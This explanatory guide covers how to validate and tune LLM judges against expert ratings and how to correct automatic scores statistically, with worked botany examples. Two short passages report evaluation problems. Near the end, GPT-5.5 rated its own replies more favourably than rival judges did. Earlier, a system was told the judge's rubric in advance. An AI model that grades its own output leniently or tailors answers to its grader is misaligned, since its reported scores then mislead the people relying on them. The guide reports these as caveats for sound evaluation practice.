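Pakull and colleagues also calculated how many decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts, using a judge that had done well in each format. The rating changed in 57.2% of cases, and the preferred text changed in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons. When the task was to detect errors in letters to cancer patients, the judge missed 10% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical (95% interval 5–18%).

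That 10% came from the most sensitive set-up, which also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts on this task (0.52, against a median of about 0.84) because it raised so many false alarms. The least sensitive set-up caught only 13% of the serious errors. A version of the first model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the serious errors, compared with 90% without reasoning.

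Detailed written rules increased the share of serious errors that four of the six judges detected by 7 to 10 percentage points, but made all six worse at scoring summaries. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the rules replaced the judges' existing understanding of words such as "thorough". The detection and scoring tests also used different texts, but a team still can't assume that a prompt that improves detection will also improve scoring.

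### Testing detection and severity separately

A validation study can find out which step a judge fails at by testing each one on the same answers.

1. **Agree on what makes an error serious.** Before they see the answers, the experts define levels by their consequences for the reader. For scientific answers, an error might be minor if the reader's conclusion would still be right, major if it would be wrong, and critical if acting on it could hurt somebody or ruin an experiment. Answer A's mistake about the red pigment would be major.
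2. **Test detection.** The experts and the judge each list the errors they find, without giving a score, and a person matches the lists as in the completeness test. The researchers report the share of errors that the judge caught at each level, along with its false alarms.
3. **Test severity.** The judge receives the experts' list of errors and assigns a level to each. If it agrees with the experts here but scored the answers badly, it was probably missing errors. If it still disagrees, a better source or a longer search for mistakes won't solve the problem.
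4. **Test the final score.** A judge might pass both earlier tests and still combine its findings badly, for example by letting five correct details outweigh one critical mistake. Pairs of answers that differ only in the seriousness of one error can reveal this.

The serious errors in the sample should include some that occur naturally in the kind of text the judge will grade. A judge that has learned to recognise the typical mistakes of language models may do much worse on a student's exam or a scientist's draft.

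## Improving the judge with expert labels

A team can often improve a judge that performs worse than the experts. The remedies below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the first requires no expert labels.

### Telling the judge which sources are real

In the climate benchmark by Huebscher and colleagues, a program opens every link in an answer, and the judge's prompt lists the invalid ones. To see what each part of the setup contributed, the researchers changed one part at a time and recalculated the systems' Elo ratings.

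| Judge's set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human-edited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 1157 | 1144 | 1019 | 968 | 945 |
| No evidence check | 1230 | 1087 | 1321 | 1055 | 749 |
| No question-specific rubrics | 1185 | 1165 | 1016 | 955 | 869 |
| Rubrics as drafted by a model, before scientists edited them | 1143 | 1145 | 1021 | 970 | 946 |
| Weaker judge model | 1096 | 1139 | 1011 | 962 | 1010 |
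| Plain request to pick the better answer | 1314 | 1094 | 1504 | 1037 | 567 |

The researchers call the evidence check the most important component. Without it, o3 came first, although it had invented about a quarter of its links. With it, o3 dropped to third, closer to the fourth place the experts gave it, but GPT-5 came first, although the experts had ranked it last. The table contains only ratings of systems, and the researchers don't report how often each set-up agreed with the experts.

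The scientists' edits to the rubrics changed no system's rating by more than 14 points. The model's drafts already drew on thousands of comparisons by human raters, so the scientists may have had little to add. The edits could still have improved individual verdicts without changing the system ratings much.

### Guidance notes for each question

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested giving the judge more specific help, in the form of a guidance note for each task. One expert writes the note and another in the same field reviews it. The benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. Alongside the note, the judge uses the same 101 rubric items to mark every report.

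One task concerns value iteration, a method for computing the best long-run decisions. Its note lists twelve things a good report should do. One is to explain that the method's rate of convergence depends on a discount factor and on rewards being bounded, not on whether the rewards are positive or negative. A judge with the note can look for this point even if it would have missed it otherwise. The prompt forbids high marks for a report that doesn't meet the note's requirements.

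To validate the method, two experts rated each of 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks. The ratings took an hour and a half each on average, and about 135 hours in all. The table shows how often, on average, five judges ranked two reports on the same task in the same order as the experts.

| What the judges received | Agreement with experts | Agreement between judges (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall score | 68% | 0.46 |
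| Broad dimensions | 77% | 0.32 |
| Dimensions and 101 rubric items | 76% | 0.33 |
| Guidance notes without the 101 items | 76% | not reported |
| Dimensions, 101 items and guidance notes | 84% | 0.55 |

Adding the detailed items or the notes alone to the broad dimensions did not help, but adding both did. This is plausible, since an item such as "are all claims logically derived?" is hard to apply without knowing where reports on the topic usually go wrong. But there are only 45 pairs of reports, so the eight-point gain amounts to fewer than four pairs per judge.

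The two experts ordered pairs the same way 79% of the time, and the judges ordered them the same way as the experts' average 84% of the time. The higher figure doesn't mean the judges are better than an expert, because the average of two experts is easier to match than a single expert.

### Rewriting the rubric without experts

Guidance notes take up experts' time for every new question. An approach that takes less of their time is to have a model clarify the rubric clauses on which several judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 clauses and had Opus rewrite 23 on which the judges disagreed and, as a control, 23 others. They used human labels only in the final evaluation.

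On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's α) from 0.577 to 0.646, compared with 0.572 for the control. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference in Kendall's tau −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, the rewriting had no effect that met the standards the researchers had set in advance. The medical result is a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items.

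Han and Kim explain that a model can make an ambiguous clause clear without knowing which meaning the human raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric gives credit if an answer "explains the red colour" of autumn leaves, and judges disagree over whether naming anthocyanins is enough. A model could rewrite the clause to accept this, and the judges would then all agree. But they would all be wrong if the plant physiologist who wrote the clause wanted answers to explain why leaves make the pigment. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean.

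The *DEER* results are another reason not to use agreement between judges as the target. Adding broad dimensions raised the judges' agreement with the experts from 68% to 77% but lowered their agreement with each other from 0.46 to 0.32.

### Showing the judge what experts decided

A team can also put examples of expert verdicts in the prompt. LitJudge, the tuned judge from *LitReview Arena*, retrieves three kinds of example for each pair of literature reviews it compares, with up to three of each:

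- **Similar structure.** A program reduces each review to its headings and the first sentences of its paragraphs, maps how the paragraphs lead into each other, and finds earlier comparisons with similar maps. These examples help the judge assess structure.
- **Similar topic.** These are earlier comparisons on the closest topics. They give the judge a standard for literature coverage and for how well citations support claims.
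- **Research gaps.** These are short statements of open problems from human-written reviews, chosen to be relevant but different from each other. They help the judge assess suggestions for further research.

The first two kinds of example include both reviews and the experts' verdicts on all five dimensions. The table compares LitJudge with the same model, Qwen3-235B, given either no examples or the same number of random ones.

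| Dimension | No examples | Random examples | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.552 | 0.484 | 0.576 |
| Claim support | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.673 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.649 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.792 |

The researchers call these figures accuracies in the text, but their tables label them as rank correlations between the judge's ranking of ten sources (nine AI systems and human authors) and the experts' ranking. The tables must be right, because they list the untuned judge's accuracy on overall usefulness separately, as 61%. The rise from 0.467 to 0.792 therefore means that the judge's ranking moved closer to the experts', not that its share of correct verdicts rose from 47% to 79%. The researchers report no accuracy on single comparisons for LitJudge in the main study. They also describe its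 alignment with experts as comparable to the experts' consistency with each other, but the experts' 86% is agreement on single comparisons, not a correlation between rankings.

A correlation over ten sources can rise a lot when the rank of one source changes. The untuned judge had ranked human drafts eighth, while the experts ranked them first. A judge that made only this mistake, and otherwise ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, would have a correlation of 0.66. Much of LitJudge's gain could therefore come from learning that experts prefer human drafts, which it would learn quickly from the examples. That may be an improvement, but it wouldn't help a team choose between two AI systems.

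It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new reviews. The researchers used 500 comparisons "for calibration and evaluation" and don't describe a split between the two. If the examples include other comparisons of the same drafts, the judge may have had the experts' ratings of a draft before rating it. The paper charts a separate test on held-out subfields of AI, which is better evidence, but the headline figures don't come from that test.

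About half of the gain on overall usefulness came from adding any examples. Switching from Qwen to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples helped slightly more than using LitJudge with Qwen. Claude reached 0.809 without examples and 0.976 with LitJudge's examples.

Examples don't always help. Buckley and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, five answers with physicians' scores, and its agreement with physicians on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. Five fixed examples may be less useful than examples chosen to resemble the answer being judged. Buckley and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that writes many versions of a prompt and keeps the one whose scores best match the physicians' on a validation set. It lowered agreement on decisions about tests and treatment from 72% to 63%.

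### Weighting several judges

Kong and colleagues combined six commercial models into one judge for answers about farming and climate change. On each dimension, a model's weight depends on its Cohen's kappa with experts:

wᵢ = max(κᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(κⱼ, 0)

The combined score is the weighted average of the models' scores. A model that agrees with experts no better than chance gets no weight. Weights can also differ by criterion, so a model can count heavily for citations but little for completeness. The method is cheap if expert labels already exist, as they did here, from an earlier study. The researchers call the combined judge the most consistent they observed, but they give no figure for its agreement with experts on new answers.

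Figures from Buckley and colleagues suggest that weighting judges by their agreement with experts may improve only slightly on a plain average. On their diagnostic reasoning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%. A plain average of the three judges' scores agreed on only 44%, much worse than Gemini alone. The judges' weighted kappas were 0.80, 0.54 and 0.48, which the formula turns into weights of 44%, 30% and 26%. GPT-5 and Claude, the two stricter judges, would still hold more than half the weight, so the combined average score would be about 65% of the maximum, compared with 63% with equal weights and 74% from the physicians.

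Weighting can reduce random errors that differ between judges. It does little when all the judges are too strict or all are too lenient. If one judge is much better than the others, a team should probably use that judge alone.

### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores and called the result PrecepTron. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The training data covered 2 to 46 medical cases, depending on the task, and they tested the judge on other cases. The table gives agreement with physicians, with weighted κ in brackets.

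| Task | Before training | After training | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnoses for real emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Decisions about tests and treatment | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |

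Agreement rose on all five tasks. On diagnostic reasoning, the improvement took only 93 scored answers to two cases, though the test covered only four other cases. On the emergency patients, κ fell even though percentage agreement rose, so the judge may have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones there.

Physicians had given mostly high scores, so the researchers repeated the rarer low-scored answers up to five times each during training. Without this step, κ on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 on average over three training runs, while percentage agreement barely changed (79% to 77%).

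A hospital can run a model of this size on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an outside company. For many teams, that will matter more than a few more points of agreement with the experts.

### Training a judge on thousands of scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues had far more data, with 25,139 sets of ratings that scientists gave to research ideas based on the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 scientists spent about 15 minutes each on average, or roughly 1,700 hours in all. The researchers used the ratings to form pairs of ideas in which the same scientist preferred one to the other, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to score the preferred idea higher.

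Their method builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one idea wins. A common form of the training penalty is

−log σ(s₁ − s₂ − m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here s₁ is the model's score for the preferred idea, s₂ is its score for the other, and m is a margin that grows with the gap between the scientist's ratings. If the scientist rated the ideas 8 and 2, the model has to separate their scores by more than if the ratings were 6 and 5.

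On held-out pairs in biology, the trained judge picked the idea the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. The figures for social science were 64%, 62% and 67%. The best of three ready-made models trained on general human preferences scored 49%, 53% and 55%.

The judge's 69% is higher than the 61% agreement between peer reviewers that the researchers use as a benchmark, but those reviewers were choosing between whole conference papers, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge is better than human experts. An untrained judge that could search the web scored the preferred idea higher for novelty in only 43% of pairs. Some of the gap between the two judges comes from the untrained one giving many ideas nearly the same score, so the gap probably overstates how much the model learned about novelty from training.

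### How tuning goes wrong

The most common mistake is to adjust a judge until it matches a set of expert labels and then report its agreement with those same labels. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 45 pairs of reports, and each prompt would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller in practice, but measuring it requires testing on new reports.

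Han and colleagues ran this risk when they chose their judge model. They tested five models on the 45 expert-rated reports and picked GPT-5.2, which agreed with the experts on 89% of pairs. The much cheaper GPT-5-mini agreed on 87%, a difference of one pair. They also compared scoring scales on the same reports. GPT-5.2 may well be the best of the five, but the 89% probably slightly overstates its agreement with experts.

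Rubrics can also become out of date. Huebscher and colleagues built theirs from answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and human-edited versions of its drafts. Removing the rubrics changed the ranking only among the weaker systems, with the human-edited answers falling to last place. The rubrics apparently reflected the strengths and faults of the older answers and helped little in judging GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers conclude that rubrics have to change as models improve.

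Developers can make a good judge less reliable by tailoring their system's answers to it. Kong and colleagues told their answering system how the judge would grade it. Without the prompt that contained this information, the system's score for context fell from 3.0 to 1.78 out of 3, but its score for accuracy rose slightly, from 2.78 to 2.86. The information may have made the answers more useful, but only experts who hadn't seen the rubric could confirm that.

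Finally, a judge trained on a panel's verdicts learns the panel's habits as well as its knowledge. In one test, GPT-5 was given only the first few words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and it suggested three causes involving an abnormal heart rhythm. The correct diagnosis was a hole between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier treatment for such a rhythm. PrecepTron gave the answer full marks, which should require that diagnosis to be on the list. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this leniency from the physicians' grading it was trained to reproduce.

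*LitReview Arena* warns similarly about research fashions. If the examples come from reviews that favour popular topics and a familiar layout, the judge may mark down an unusual review that is just as good, and more labels from the same panel won't correct this.

### A safe way to tune and test

1. **Split the questions before tuning anything.** All answers to one question belong in the same set. Otherwise the judge can learn from one answer what the experts wanted to see in another. Buckley and colleagues used about 20% of the cases for training on their larger tasks and kept the rest for testing.
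2. **Hold back some systems as well.** With 60 questions and six systems, a team might tune on the answers to 20 questions from four systems, which gives 80 answers. It would test on the other 40 questions with all six systems and report the two unfamiliar ones separately. If agreement is much lower for those two, the judge has learned the quirks of the other four. The newest systems are the best ones to hold back, because the judge will soon have to grade others like them.
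3. **Include poor answers in the tuning set.** Buckley and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 scored answers of widely varying quality, with at least two physicians scoring each. A set drawn only from a strong model contains too few bad answers to learn from.
4. **Make every choice within the tuning set.** The team should keep part of it aside for comparing prompts, models, weights and cut-offs. It makes sense to try a stronger model first, then an evidence check and guidance notes, and to train a judge only if these aren't enough.
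5. **Separate the people as well as the answers.** Some of the experts who label the test set should not have labelled the tuning set, or shared habits will pass for accuracy. If the judge uses guidance notes, the experts who write the notes for the test questions should not also rate the answers.
6. **Freeze the judge and test it once.** The tuned and untuned versions should grade the same test answers, so that the team can measure the gain directly.
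7. **Replace a test set after using it to make changes.** If the team sees the results and goes back to adjust the prompt, those answers have become tuning data, and the next test needs new questions and new expert labels.

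## Correcting automatic scores with a small expert sample

Tuning rarely removes all of a judge's errors, and averaging its verdicts over thousands of answers doesn't cancel them out if most of them go in the same direction. But a team that needs only an average, such as the share of a system's answers that experts would pass, can correct that average. Experts label a random sample of the answers, and the team uses the judge's errors on that sample to adjust its average on the rest. The sample has to be random so that the judge's errors on it are typical of its errors elsewhere.

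In an invented example, a system answers 2,200 botany questions. The team picks 200 of the answers at random, and both an automatic judge and a group of plant physiologists grade them. The judge alone grades the other 2,000 and passes 80% of them.

| | Experts: pass | Experts: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 134 | 30 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 30 |

The experts pass 140 of the 200 answers (70%) and the judge passes 164 (82%).

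### Two ways to correct the average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's mean error from its average:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers − mean of (judge − expert) on the labelled answers

On the labelled answers, the judge's pass rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 12 points = 68%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because a judge that is too lenient raises both the 80% and the 12 points by the same amount.

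The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, has two parts:

SE² = p(1 − p)/n + s²/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the n unlabelled answers, and s² is the variance of its errors on the m labelled ones. The judge made 30 errors of +1 and 6 of −1, so s² is 0.166, and the standard error is √(0.16/2,000 + 0.166/200), or 3.0 points. Nearly all of it comes from having only 200 expert labels, so running the judge on another 20,000 answers would hardly reduce it.

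The second method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity (q₁), the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity (q₀), the share of bad answers it fails. Here q₁ is 134/140, or 0.957, and q₀ is 30/60, or 0.5. If experts would pass a share θ of the answers, the judge passes most of those and wrongly passes some of the others:

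p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, the corrected score is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1)/0.457, or about 66%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the experts'. The corrected score has a standard error of about 5.8 points, based on a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

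The equation for p also shows that a lenient judge understates progress. If the system's true pass rate rose from 70% to 80%, this judge's pass rate would rise by only 4.6 points.

### What the judge adds to the experts' labels

The team could also ignore the judge and report the experts' own 70%. That estimate and both corrections are versions of one formula:

estimate = 70% + λ × (80% − 82%)

The judge passed slightly fewer of the 2,000 answers than of the 200, which suggests that the 2,000 are slightly worse. The weight λ sets how much to make of this. It is 0 if the team ignores the judge, 1 for PPI and 1/J for the sensitivity-specificity correction. A version called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the standard error smallest:

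λ = Cov(expert, judge) / ((1 + m/n) × Var(judge))

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 80% | 0.9 points | – |
| Experts alone | 0 | 70% | 3.2 points | 200 |
| PPI | 1 | 68% | 3.0 points | about 230 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 69% | 2.8 points | about 270 |
| Sensitivity-specificity | 2.19 | 66% | 5.8 points | about 60 |

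The uncorrected score has by far the smallest standard error but is about ten points too high. PPI removes that bias, but the judge's 2,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 30 extra expert labels would, or 70 with the best λ. The sensitivity-specificity correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it more than doubles a two-point gap that may be due to chance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. Estimating all the unknown rates together by maximum likelihood does as well as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method of this kind that lets the judge's reliability vary between groups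 of answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on public votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as the labelled sample. For some pairings, the 90% interval around the judge's raw score missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. PPI++ gave reliable intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the sensitivity-specificity correction. But a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so using these judges does not seem to have reduced the number of labels needed.

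Lee and colleagues worked out when the sensitivity-specificity correction beats expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, when half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on chat comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

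### How many labels a judge can save

How far the judge's scores can reduce the number of expert labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an unbiased correction using m expert labels can be no more precise than an estimate from m/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone, however many answers the judge grades. In the botany example, ρ² is about 0.30, so a correction using 200 expert labels can be at most as precise as an estimate from about 285 expert labels alone.

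They also prove that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert labels. This limit rests on several assumptions:

- The experts' verdicts and the judge's are both pass or fail. For judges that give graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for PPI.
- The labelled answers are a random sample.
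- The correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, the limit covers judges that agree with experts on 50% to 80% of them.

The last assumption is that judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. If judging is much easier, the judge can save more. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. An expert-written checklist might make judging that much easier, but experts have to spend time writing it.

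A good judge doesn't necessarily reach the limit. The botany judge is wrong on 18% of the answers and the system on 30%, so the limit would be 3.3, but the actual gain is at most 1.4. High agreement between the judge and the experts doesn't guarantee any saving either, since they may agree only because both pass nearly every answer.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and on Zheng and colleagues' chat comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when a leading model judged a weaker one. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may correlate better with experts, but they also have to grade newer models, and the limit depends on the gap between the judge and the model it grades.

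In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) uses the same relationship to plan how many expert labels a study needs. To match the precision of n* expert labels, a team needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts. With ρ² at 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 without the judge. With the botany judge, a team would need at least 140 to match that precision. Kim recommends estimating ρ² from a pilot and planning with a cautiously low value, because a value that is too high leaves the study with too few labels.

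*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a product-search case in which a quality score estimated from 30 human-labelled queries had a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced the standard error to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give without the verdicts. The verdicts cost $946. At the same cost per query, verdicts on 3,000 queries would have cost about $47 and given nearly the same precision.

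### Which answers the experts should label

A simple random sample is safe, but a team can do better by using the judge's verdicts to plan the sample. The team divides the answers into those the judge passed and those it failed, has experts label a random sample from each group, and weights each group's expert pass rate by the group's share of all answers. With the pass rates from the botany example, the estimate is 0.8 × (134/164) + 0.2 × (6/36), or 69%.

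The ideal number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the experts' verdicts within it. In the botany example, the experts overrule 18% of the judge's passes and 17% of its fails, so the verdicts vary about equally in both groups. The best division of 200 labels is therefore 161 passes and 39 fails, which is close to the groups' shares of all answers. This gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, as good as PPI++, without choosing λ. Labeling 100 answers from each group would raise the standard error to 3.2 points, no better than using no judge.

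Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach on data that people had already labelled in full. They hid the labels, revealed only those that each method selected, and compared the results with those from the full set. The labels were mostly general preferences between answers, plus judgments on whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. When labelling a quarter of the items, they sorted the answers into ten groups by the judge's score and labelled the same share of each group.

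Without the groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. With the groups, adding a PPI-style correction could have reduced the error by at most about 5%, even with the best fixed λ for each group, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the judge's scores. But ten groups can be too many for a small sample. With 100 labels on a dataset with four task categories, five groups per category worked better than ten.

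Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to the groups in which the judge seemed less certain. For the 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about its highest-scoring answers, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, but human raters had accepted only 77% of those answers. Using a judge's confidence to decide where experts are unnecessary is therefore risky, and Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling.

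The sensitivity-specificity correction needs a different balance, between answers that the experts pass and answers that they fail. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten of each as a pilot, then setting the ratio of failed to passed answers at

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

For the botany judge, this gives 92 failed answers and 108 passed ones instead of 60 and 140, and reduces the standard error from 5.8 to about 5.2 points. But nobody knows which answers the experts will fail until the experts have labelled them. A team can use this method if it already has a stock of labelled answers, but otherwise it has to pay for labels it won't use.

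If a judge predicts expert ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others, experts should label more answers on the dimensions it predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 ratings and 0.3 for the other. The best plan uses 33 expert labels on the first half and 61 on the second, for a total of 94. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101, so the uneven plan is worthwhile only when the difference in ρ² is large.

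A team that samples some kinds of answer more heavily than others has to weight the labels to compensate. Without such weights, the balanced validation sample in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, for example, would give the wrong correction for the whole benchmark. Choosing new items based on earlier labels causes further problems because most of these methods assume a fixed sampling plan, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. When Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to decide where to sample next and then included those labels in the estimate, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

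### Comparing two models

Uncorrected scores are even less reliable for comparing models, because the judge's errors can go in opposite directions for different models. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can score one model up to ten points too high and another up to ten points too low. Without further assumptions, its raw scores can't reliably rank two models that are less than 20 points apart.

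With PPI, each system needs its own expert labels, because the judge's overall error on an older system may not apply to a new one. Suppose a new botany system answers only 50% of questions well, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The judge passes 73% of the new system's answers, and subtracting the old 12-point error gives 61%. The sensitivity-specificity correction gives the right answer, 50%, and Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason. But old labels can be reused this way only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

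*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key rather than a panel of experts. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the table shows results for the rest.

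| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma looked worse even though it was the better model. Using Qwen's error rates for both models amplified the mistake, because with shared rates the correction divides the raw difference by J, and −12.7 divided by 0.382 is about −33. This result has the wrong sign, and its interval is far from the true difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal.

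Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the correct leader but overstated the lead by more than nine points. Chance probably explains most of this overstatement, although Fiedler attributes it to the judge's poor quality. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled sample, which was unrepresentative here. The published error rates imply that Gemma led by 12.6 points on the labelled third of the questions.

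Finding no clear difference in the judge's J between the models is not enough to justify sharing labels between them. In mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, yet using shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when the models were practically tied. It is safer to label both models' answers to the same questions. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, each with an interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or clearly differs between the models.

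Comparing two versions of a model can take fewer labels, because labelling a case where both give the same answer can't reveal a difference between them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) therefore has people label only the cases where the versions disagree. An automatic judge can prioritize the most suspicious of these, provided every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. A bad judge then wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. The method suits classifications and short answers better than research reports, since two long reports will almost never be the same.

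### What correction cannot repair

Correcting the average score doesn't correct individual verdicts. The botany judge passed 1,600 of the 2,000 unlabelled answers, and about 290 of those passes are probably wrong. Neither method identifies which ones, so readers may still receive answers that should have failed.

The experts' mistakes also carry over into the corrected average. PPI's 68% estimates the share of answers these physiologists would pass. If they tend to overlook outdated claims about leaf pigments, the estimate is too high, and more labels from them will make it more precise without correcting that error. Kim says her method doesn't address unreliable or inconsistent raters. In a field where experts disagree, a second panel could give the same answers a noticeably different pass rate.

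The correction applies only to answers like those the experts labelled. A new model, a new prompt or harder questions can change the judge's errors, and its scores won't reliably show the change, so the team needs new expert labels. If the team replaces only the judge, it can measure the new judge's errors by having it grade the answers that experts have already labelled.

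## Deciding which answers experts must still review

Correcting the average of an automatic judge's verdicts doesn't correct the individual verdicts, so a team also has to decide which answers experts should review. Experts can review every answer, a random sample, only the answers the judge marks as doubtful, or none. The choice depends mainly on what the team will do with the verdicts.

| Decision | Suitable review | Reason |
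|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Random audit of each system's answers | Errors on single answers partly cancel, but the judge may favour one system |
| Tracking a model during development | Automatic scoring, with an audit at intervals | The team needs quick scores, and the judge's bias can change as the model does |
| Approving single answers, with some errors tolerable | Review of flagged answers and a random audit of the rest | Flags find errors cheaply but miss those that all the judges share |
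| Approving single answers, when one error could do serious harm | Full expert review | An audit can't rule out rare errors |

Automatic scoring alone is enough to roughly rank AI systems that differ greatly in quality, such as the nine in *LitReview Arena*. Even then, a company's model should not be the only judge of its own answers. In Afrasyab's study of replies to health messages that were cut off, GPT-5.5 labeled 14% of its own replies overconfident, which ranked it second of four models. Judges from the three other companies labeled 30% of them overconfident, which ranked it third. Removing any single judge from the full panel did not change the panel's ranking.

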